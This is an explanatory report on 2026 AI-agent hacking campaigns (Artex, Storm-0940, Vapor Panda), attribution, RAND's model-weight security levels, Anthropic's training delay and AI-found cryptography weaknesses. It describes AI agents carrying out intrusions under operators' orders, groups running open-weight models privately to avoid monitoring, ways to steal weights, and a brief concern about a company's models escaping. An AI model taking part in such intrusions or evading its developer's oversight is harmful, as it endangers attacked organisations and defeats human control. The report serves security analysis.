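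The FBI issued its alert on 13 November, and *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes it at length. Attackers had used Artex since at least August, and in some cases they went from choosing a target to having administrator access in under three hours. Researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex consoles, the control pages from which a user directs the agents, exposed on the public internet. Both figures are less alarming than they look, because the three-hour figure describes only the fastest cases and some of the consoles presumably belonged to people testing their own networks.

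Microsoft published the most detailed account of a single campaign. In October it said that a group it calls Storm-0940 and describes as aligned with the Chinese state had used Artex against hundreds of organisations. The best-known victim was ConnectWise, whose software helps IT firms manage their clients' systems. Its backup service had standing permission to access customers' Microsoft accounts. The hackers stole the credentials the service used for this access, then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers.

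The AI's part in this success is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group also made more than 151,000 automated password guesses against 327 accounts, all of which failed. The stolen credentials worked far better. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 customers, with more than 300 successes, but thought the orderly sweep looked like "a script working from a target list". An ordinary script could have done that part years ago. Nobody has said publicly how the hackers stole the credentials. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the group's targeting failed, though it gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations".

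### The intrusions at US agencies

American officials have said very little on the record about Artex and the break-ins at federal agencies. When the New York Times reported on 4 December that hackers tied to China were suspects, the FBI, CISA and the CIA declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. CISA issued a general alert that week saying it was seeing tools like Artex more and more often. In its November alert, the FBI had not connected Artex to any break-in at a federal agency.

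Newspapers have reported much more, mostly citing unnamed officials. On 24 November the New York Times and Nextgov reported that attackers had allegedly used Artex against the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images (Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, recounts both reports). The CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing publicly available information. A US official told the Associated Press that the breach involved no classified information and that the agency had resolved it. The December report added the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database used by police forces across the country. Raw Story's *Trump's boast comes back to haunt him amid alarming new revelations* (2026) describes officials as increasingly confident that the hackers had links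 to China.

Investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. No one has shown publicly that one group carried out all the break-ins, or that the Chinese government ordered them. Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not settle this, because many other groups use the same tool.

The break-ins may also have been less deliberate than the list of victims suggests. Artex works partly by flooding networks with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws, so an agency could become a victim because it was slow to update a server. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, The New York Times reported that it was unclear whether these intrusions differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier Chinese campaigns, though specialists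 found it unusual to see so many at once.

China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. It accused the United States of spreading disinformation for political purposes and called for more dialogue and new international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

### What automation changes

The clearest comparison with the 2025 operation is a campaign that the American security company CrowdStrike disclosed on 29 October 2026. CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group it has tracked since 2021.

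| | GTG-1002, September 2025 | Vapor Panda, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | About 30 | More than 200 in 11 days |
| Successful break-ins | As many as four | Nine confirmed, about 140 in the company's wider estimate |
| Software | The group's own framework | Artex, which anyone could download |
| AI model | Claude | Mostly DeepSeek, plus one that CrowdStrike could not identify |
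| Human role | Choosing targets and approving major steps | Choosing targets and stepping in at decision points |

The number of targets grew about sevenfold, and all the activity in the second campaign came from one Artex controller. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that the estimate of 140 includes break-ins in which the company has only moderate confidence. Vapor Panda's success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 70%, compared with about 13% for the earlier group, so nobody can say whether the rate improved.

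Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while the Artex AI framework could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands lead nowhere, so the work does not necessarily go 37 times faster, but an agent that fails can immediately try something else. In one case Microsoft observed, an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for carelessly published passwords and keys to taking data from a cloud storage vault, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). A security team that checks its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop such a theft.

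Human decisions still slow some campaigns down. The security company Kaspersky described Chinese-speaking hackers who broke into an educational institution by hand and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the administrators' accounts (Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026)). Google's researchers said in the autumn of 2026 that they had no evidence of hacking without any human involvement (iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*).

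Automation also reduces the staff an operation needs. CrowdStrike expects tools like Artex to allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously", according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). A Russian-speaking criminal had already done something similar in early 2026, using commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls with weak passwords and exposed controls, according to Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*.

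Even a large intelligence service has never had enough hackers to study every organisation of possible interest. A small AI start-up or a supplier of chip-making parts was once fairly safe because it wasn't worth a month of a specialist's time. That protection weakens if AI agents can do the work. Vapor Panda's American targets in October included semiconductor, pharmaceutical and nuclear organisations. CrowdStrike had not seen the group in those industries before.

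These AI agents cost little to run. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens of text. That would cost $140 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, or $7,000 at $5 per million. A state would readily pay either sum for a foreign ministry's email. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have paid even less by running models on its own machines.

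Running the model privately also helps spies avoid detection. Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 and close its accounts because every request passed through the company's service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a group can run them on its own computers, where no company can see what it is doing or cut it off. Governments that rely on AI developers to detect spies will therefore mainly catch those who use closed models.

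### Who is behind the agent?

Spies and criminals now both use Artex. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it, including Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telephone companies; two North Korean groups; and Storm-3358, which Microsoft described as financially motivated. Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly listed Storm-3358 among the Chinese state's hackers, an easy error to make when spies and criminals use methods that look the same.

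A public tool is much weaker evidence than the rare code that linked Stuxnet to Duqu. Suppose an investigator initially thinks a break-in is equally likely to be the work of Chinese hackers or someone else. Finding a private tool that Chinese hackers use ten times as often as others do would raise the chance of a Chinese culprit to 91%. Finding a public tool that they use only one and a half times as often would raise it to 60%. Even if the culprit is in China, it could be a criminal with no connection to the government.

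The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it can be to identify an attacker. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, because the AI hacking tool, Artex, came from China and instructions were written in Chinese. The instructions are reasonable evidence, but the tool's origin adds very little, since anyone could download it. South Korean police later arrested seven members of a gang that had attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with Artex, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

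The nationality of the AI model is also a poor clue to who carried out an attack. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that in November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed Chinese models for AI attacks and offered no evidence. Even if he was right about the models, the attackers may not have been Chinese, because a criminal in Cambodia can run DeepSeek as easily as an officer in Beijing can. The Chinese-backed group in Anthropic's account used an American model.

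An agent also hides its operator's personal habits. It can work all night, so the timing of its commands is weak evidence of where the operator lives, and the phrasing of its code comes from the model. Hackers could already conceal their location behind networks of hijacked devices. Microsoft found that Artex is conspicuous and hard to disguise because it sends rapid bursts of varied requests. This helps defenders detect the tool but not identify the person using it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects detection to become harder if developers build later tools for stealth.

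Some good evidence for attribution remains. CrowdStrike connected its October case to Vapor Panda partly through servers it associated with the group, and the hackers installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy at the nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed their activity. The operator also gave the agent older stolen material to use against a Greek government body: a 2022 file from the body's mail server and a key from an email leak in May 2024. Such material can link a new break-in to an earlier one, unless the thief sold it or passed it on. CrowdStrike did not name the Greek body, but the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority confirmed that a known Chinese group had attacked the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*.

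The choice of targets also still helps identify who is behind an operation. A bank's customer records are easy to sell, while a foreign ministry's internal email is most useful to another government. In the Kaspersky case, the hackers restarted their control server mostly during business hours, so the people running an agent may reveal their working hours even if the agent's own activity does not.

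AI agents also produce evidence that investigators seldom had before, because an operator has to tell an agent what to do. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a person gave orders in Chinese, for example to collect administrators' passwords and to find computers that lacked CrowdStrike's protective software. Such records could ease the cybersecurity dilemma by revealing an intruder's motive. An order to copy a ministry's email points to espionage, while an order to map a power station's controls would point to preparation for sabotage. Investigators can obtain the transcripts only when hackers are careless, and hackers who expect them to be read could plant false ones.

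Larger operations are harder to keep secret. If each of 200 victims independently has a 1% chance of finding evidence that identifies the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Once investigators link the break-ins to the same controller, as CrowdStrike did, they have a case against the operator for all of them. AI agents therefore probably make a single intrusion harder to attribute but a very large campaign easier to attribute. A state that cares about deniability would do better to use agents against a few targets than against hundreds.

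### "We spy on China, they spy on us"

President Trump has treated Chinese hacking as normal. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that he had asked about Chinese cyberattacks and that Xi had raised American ones. "We spy like hell on them, too," he said, according to NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them* (2026). In a Fox News interview in November he said, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and added that he thought the Americans did it better. ChinaTechNews' *'We Spy Better Than China'* (2026) quoted the remark on 19 November, two weeks before the New York Times reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of breaking into the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Some outlets nevertheless presented it as his response to those break-ins.

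Others in Washington responded differently to the December report. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, described the news as "a call to action" and wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which has lost many staff to job cuts.

Trump's candour in saying that both countries spy has some merit. It fits the view that American officials took in 2015, when they called the theft of their own personnel records legitimate espionage. A president who admits that both sides spy is under less pressure to retaliate each time an intrusion becomes public, and scholars who see hacking as an intelligence contest would expect such tolerance to keep the peace. Beijing may also find the admission more credible than a claim of innocence.

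But Trump's remarks cover much more than the spying that American officials defended in 2015. In a Fox News interview during the Beijing visit, he recalled an interviewer's complaint that the Chinese "steal this, they steal that" and answered, "We do it to them, too," according to Inquisitr's *Trump Drops Bombshell Confession on China Spying During Three Day Visit* (2026). He also said that he had spoken to Xi "very strongly" about it and wanted it to stop. When reporters asked about Chinese code hidden in American infrastructure, he said this was very possible and that "we're doing things to them", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Gives Bonkers Approval to Massive Foreign Spying Ops* (2026). Such code could be preparation for sabotage. If everything from reading email to preparing a blackout counts as normal state behavior, neither government can tell which acts the other would not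 tolerate.

The rest of the US government has continued to treat spying as unacceptable, seizing Chinese hackers' web domains and imposing sanctions over stolen AI secrets. China has not accepted mutual spying either. It denies its own operations and can quote Trump's admissions to its advantage. The two countries routinely spy on each other, but they have not agreed on what that spying may include.

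AI agents make the lack of limits on espionage more serious. Governments learned to tolerate foreign spying when each break-in took weeks of skilled work, which kept the number of break-ins down. They may be less tolerant of hundreds in a fortnight, especially since spying on that scale disrupts its victims even when the spies damage nothing. ConnectWise suspended its backup service for days while it dealt with the stolen credentials. At one of its customers, the hackers planted new credentials that would stay valid until 2028, so securing the backup service was not enough to lock them out.

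## How well AI companies can protect model weights from states

An agency that broke into an AI company could gain the most in a single theft by copying its model weights, because whoever has the weights has the model. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, had serious gaps in their defences against state hackers. The report relied on a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024.

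### RAND's scale

By 2024 several AI companies had promised to guard their models more closely as the models became more capable, but they had not defined what that meant in practice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed an answer. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are everyday crimes, such as guessing a password or exploiting an old, unfixed flaw. Others include bribery, distillation, planting a spy among job applicants, reading the faint signals that computers emit and, at the extreme, seizing the building with soldiers. RAND found real cases of most of these attacks.

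RAND then sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method. One method is to find and exploit a flaw in the software that trains and runs a model. In its summary of the study, RAND (2024) gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of doing this and a leading state more than 80%.

Those figures are for a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences, so a leading AI company should do better. But attackers can try repeatedly, and five independent attempts with a 20% chance each have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

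Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for states. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may have no protection against those eight.

Each of RAND's security levels describes the protection needed against one class of attacker, and each includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what RAND requires |
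|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, regular software updates, access only for people who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive action, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
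| SL4 | Leading states in their routine operations | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A company needs many more layers of security against a strong attacker, because that attacker will get through most of them. If a state can defeat any one layer 80% of the time, it will get through two layers 64% of the time, four layers 41% and eight layers 17%. Extra layers help this much only if they are independent. If one administrator's account opens all eight, the state needs to compromise only that account.

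RAND offers the levels as guidance, and nobody certifies companies against them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

The Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Some accounts of the report, such as *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), put both companies below SL3. SL3 is the lowest level that covers insiders, so a company below it may be vulnerable to its own employees as well as to foreign governments.

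Even a company that fully meets SL3 should not expect to keep out a capable state, because SL4 is the level meant to stop routine state operations. RAND thinks the leading countries can carry out more than 100 of these operations a year. If the reported ratings are right, a foreign agency could have a good chance of stealing the weights even if the theft were not a national priority.

According to Protothema, Anthropic said that stopping advanced state hackers would take more investment and that protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security. OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company claimed in that report that it could stop a determined state.

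In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It now had a model, Mythos, capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It was also using so many AI agents internally that its usual ways of controlling and monitoring access no longer suited them, so it has to worry about its own models escaping as well as about spies.

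A single grade for a whole company can also be misleading, because RAND's levels describe the security of a particular system. A developer may keep copies of a model on its training cluster, in researchers' test environments and on the servers that handle customer requests, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy.

AI developers store some model weights on computers owned by cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the providers that host them. It says that Anthropic promised in its responsible scaling policy (RSP), the company's own set of safety rules, to withstand corporate spies at those providers, but probably could not.

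This argument would be weaker if developers used confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI models.

The scale may also be out of date. RAND's experts judged what attackers could do in 2024, before tools like Artex let small teams attack hundreds of organisations in days. A group that RAND would have ranked below a criminal syndicate may now be able to do what only syndicates could do then. Defenders have gained too. Anthropic, for example, uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its test environments. But a company that has not improved its defences since 2024 is probably less secure than it was.

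### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, but neither looks like espionage. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted it online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Unnamed insiders told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing weights, but they gave no details that outsiders could check.

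The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups remain undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that some state has stolen a frontier model, and a 20% chance that the public would know by now if one had. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 26%.

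ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. This is slightly reassuring, because the gap would probably be smaller if they were selling services based on stolen copies of the newest American models. But an intelligence agency could keep a stolen model for its own use.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has written letters asking about known attempts. Full answers would be more useful than another estimate of a company's security level, but the answers will probably be incomplete. A company may withhold details to protect its reputation, and a government that has found a foreign spy in a company's network may prefer to keep watching the spy in secret. The answers would also leave out any attempts that nobody noticed.

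Chinese developers that publish their weights, as DeepSeek does, have less to lose from the theft of weights. An American spy would be more interested in their unreleased models and research methods.

### What stronger protection would cost

The hardest requirement of SL5 is isolation. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights would sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even approved staff could not take much data out of the room. But AI companies make money by letting millions of people use their models over the internet. In 2024, RAND did not think ordinary commercial products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it said that SL5 was not yet possible. It recommended developing special hardware to hold the weights securely while customers used the model.

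SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a server sends its customers a combined 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40 kilobytes of text. If the hardware caps outgoing data at that rate, an intruder would need 289 days to remove a one-terabyte model, compared with a little over two hours on an unrestricted one-gigabit connection. But an intruder who controlled 300 such servers could take a different piece of the model from each and finish within a day. The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and seriously hamper legitimate users.

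They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers experiment with models every day, though they can often do so through software that does not let them copy the weights. An SL4 company would also ban personal devices near the machines, periodically test its employees' integrity and vet its investors. At SL5, nobody would have unsupervised access, and executives would get personal protection.

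Supply chains may be even harder to secure. RAND wants a company at SL3 to monitor everything it buys, including air conditioners. A company at SL5 would have to use only hardware and software that it had developed itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. No AI company could do that soon, because the industry depends on a few chip manufacturers in Asia, and American data centres use Chinese electrical parts that officials suspect of containing hidden controls.

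Meeting SL5 would slow a company down. RAND expected some of the measures to take years, and the company could not repair an urgent fault if the repair meant connecting an outside device.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much work smaller improvements take. In the spring of 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. The company had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Two years earlier, RAND had urged companies to limit access to weights and thought they could do it within a year.

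States could still steal plenty from a company that secured its weights perfectly, including research notes such as the unpublished findings on encryption that alarmed the NSA in December 2026. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to obtain a developer's research methods. Weights can be stored in one file, but a method is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some methods away in a short conversation. A company could tell each researcher less, but people who cannot discuss their results work more slowly.

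Strong secrecy could also make the kind of stand-off that Barnett and Scher describe less stable, because rival governments would have to guess how advanced a project protected to SL5 standards was.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values.

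WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January. He called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

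The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will slow AI down much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model estimates a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the training run can use whatever its researchers discover. Amodei may still be right about the commercial cost, because a competitor could have the better product for those six weeks.

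If the estimate is roughly correct, AI companies have room for more security work than they tend to suggest. Six weeks of work on a company's defences is worth the loss of two or three days of progress. But RAND expects parts of SL5 to take years, and a company would probably lose more progress per week during a longer delay, because there is a limit to how much research it can do without training a new model.

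Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic gave up. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a 26 October filing to investors, which attributed the delay to protecting weights from theft. Even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

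The company's shares rose almost 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### What happened when the NSA lost its tools

The NSA's loss of its hacking tools is the best-known example of what can happen when a powerful digital secret gets out. In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of them online and offered others for sale. The public still doesn't know how the group got them.

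On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. An attacker could use it to take over an unprotected computer without a password and without its user clicking on anything. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw.

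Four weeks after the release, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts that run hospitals and other services, and the government later estimated the cost at £92 million. The outbreak slowed within hours because a British security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running.

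NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to the international networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. RAND cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The leak accounts for only part of that damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords from each computer's memory and used them to infect machines that were protected against EternalBlue.

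Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack within days. Britain and the United States did so publicly on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, although the Washington Post had already reported that the CIA reached the same conclusion in November 2017. Russia denied responsibility. The US government took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. If it took that long to blame a state for an attack that used a stolen AI model, the delay would be longer than ChinaTalk's estimate of the entire American lead in AI.

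The damage also reached Russia, which had reason to welcome the NSA's embarrassment. WannaCry infected computers at its interior ministry, and NotPetya hit the oil company Rosneft. A state that stole a frontier model and then lost control of it could suffer in the same way.

### How a stolen model differs from a leaked exploit

Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. WannaCry and NotPetya still did great damage because many organisations had not installed the update, but every computer with the update was protected from EternalBlue. An AI company, however, cannot recall stolen weights or repair them remotely. It can only warn others about what the thief may now be able to do.

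Running a stolen model takes more equipment than running EternalBlue, which worked on an ordinary computer, but how much more depends on what the model is used for. A one-terabyte model would just fit in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, so an intelligence agency could easily run a few copies for its hackers and analysts. A company that wanted to offer the model to millions of customers would need many thousands of chips, which China is short of. A lack of compute therefore limits a thief's potential earnings from a stolen model much more than its use for spying or sabotage.

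A state would also have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, whereas the Shadow Brokers published what they had. Chinese hackers had used an NSA tool in 2016, before the leak, and no worldwide outbreak followed. WannaCry came only after the leak let anyone download EternalBlue. The closest equivalent for AI would be if a thief published the weights or had them stolen in turn. Criminals could then rent a server and run the model without the developer's safeguards.

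Stolen weights may also stay dangerous for longer than a stolen exploit like EternalBlue, which depended on one flaw and lost targets as people updated their computers. A stolen model falls behind newer ones within months, but it keeps the abilities it had when it was taken. If it is good at finding software flaws, it could keep finding new ones as defenders fix the old.

The experts who spoke to the Financial Times wanted AI companies to work more closely with the US government, which has specialist skills and secret intelligence about foreign hackers. That would probably help, and RAND thought companies would need such assistance to reach SL5, but the NSA lost EternalBlue despite having the same skills and intelligence.

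## Secret cryptography research and the NSA in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published new attacks on encryption that one of its AI models had found. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding other such findings, and the NSA had reportedly asked them to pause the research, partly for fear that China would steal it. This is the clearest case so far of research becoming secret because of rivalry over AI. Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, and only the companies and a few governments know what the models found.

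### From publication to a reported pause

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, released on 28 July 2026, describes two main results. The first is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was competing to become a US standard. Such schemes prove who wrote a message or a piece of software. Cryptographers had thought that breaking HAWK's smallest version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. The model Claude Mythos Preview found it in 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The second is an attack on AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, but it works only on a weakened version and needs an impractical amount of data.

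Neither result endangered a system in use, and publishing them did some good. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day (ITWeb, *The lock that will always be broken*), so a weak scheme did not become a standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at this work at the best possible time, because the world was still choosing its next generation of encryption.

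Anthropic had given the US government advance copies. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects.

That question may already have arisen in practice. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report that names no sources, VandeHei (2026) describes private talks between the Trump administration and AI companies that had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

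The first official statements came on 2 December. The NSA told the operators of military and intelligence networks that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and called this "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. The NSA's separate warning was also for organisations that must keep secrets for decades. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* treated the difference as a dispute between agencies, although the NSA had signed both statements.

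Two days earlier, Anthropic had published different results, on how future quantum computers might attack newer encryption. Many people assumed that the NSA was reacting to those results, but an unnamed US official said it was not, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the record that there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported. The New York Times reported the same day that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and leave any follow-up to small teams in close contact with the agency.

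In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a pause.

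The news agency AFP concluded that the companies were still running tests. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) shows that AFP relied on a sentence about how slowing research would not stop adversaries, a view the companies had attributed to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The companies' remark that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release is better evidence, but a company could keep testing models after it had stopped developing the attacks the models had found.

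| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | US agencies, a British official and two companies, on the record |
| The newer US encryption standards do not share them | OpenAI and Anthropic, on the record |
| Google made similar progress | Unnamed sources |
| The NSA or the administration asked for a pause | Press reports, without official confirmation |
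| All three companies paused | Nobody; VandeHei calls it unclear |
| The government has held back unreleased models | Unnamed sources |

### Hiding, exploiting and fixing the same flaw

A spy agency that learns of a weakness in widely used encryption has three conflicting reasons to act. It can read foreign messages for as long as the people sending them trust the encryption. It has to protect its own government, which probably uses the same encryption. It also wants to keep rivals from learning of the weakness before it is fixed.

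A flaw in an encryption method can rarely be fixed quietly. A company can often fix a software flaw by sending out an update, but both ends of an encrypted connection must use the same method, so replacing it takes agreement among millions of organisations. Telling them to hurry reveals that something is wrong. The NSA tried to protect systems while keeping the flaw secret, by urging everyone to change their encryption without explaining what was wrong with it.

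A large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption in use today, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open network. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Nobody is known to have built a large enough quantum computer, but Google wants systems to be ready for one by 2029, and the quantum-computing scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that this would be wise, according to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*.

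Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, and some have the method for checking it built into the hardware. An attacker who could forge that signature could install their own firmware, and the owner might have to replace the device to stop it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists these signatures among the NSA's priorities.

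### Harvest now, decrypt later

An intelligence service can copy encrypted traffic now, store it, and read it when a quantum computer or a new mathematical method makes that possible. This is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Salt Typhoon's hackers had the kind of access this requires, since they made telephone companies' routers send them copies of passing traffic.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls this a risk, according to the text printed in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026). The NSA goes further, saying that adversaries are already doing it, but gave no example. The claim is plausible because storage is cheap and the NSA has good reason to do the same. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* says American intelligence agencies do it too.

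The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that information is at risk if the years it must stay secret, plus the years needed to replace its encryption, exceed the years until someone can break that encryption. Britain wants its most important services to replace their encryption by 2031. A message that one of them sends under the old encryption in 2030 and must keep secret for ten years is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before 2040.

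The NSA's warning offers foreign governments limited reassurance, because changing the encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied. The agency gave up some of its chances to read future messages by telling everyone to switch, which suggests that it put defence first. But it could still use the weaknesses to read foreign traffic that it recorded years ago.

### Why many cryptographers distrust the NSA

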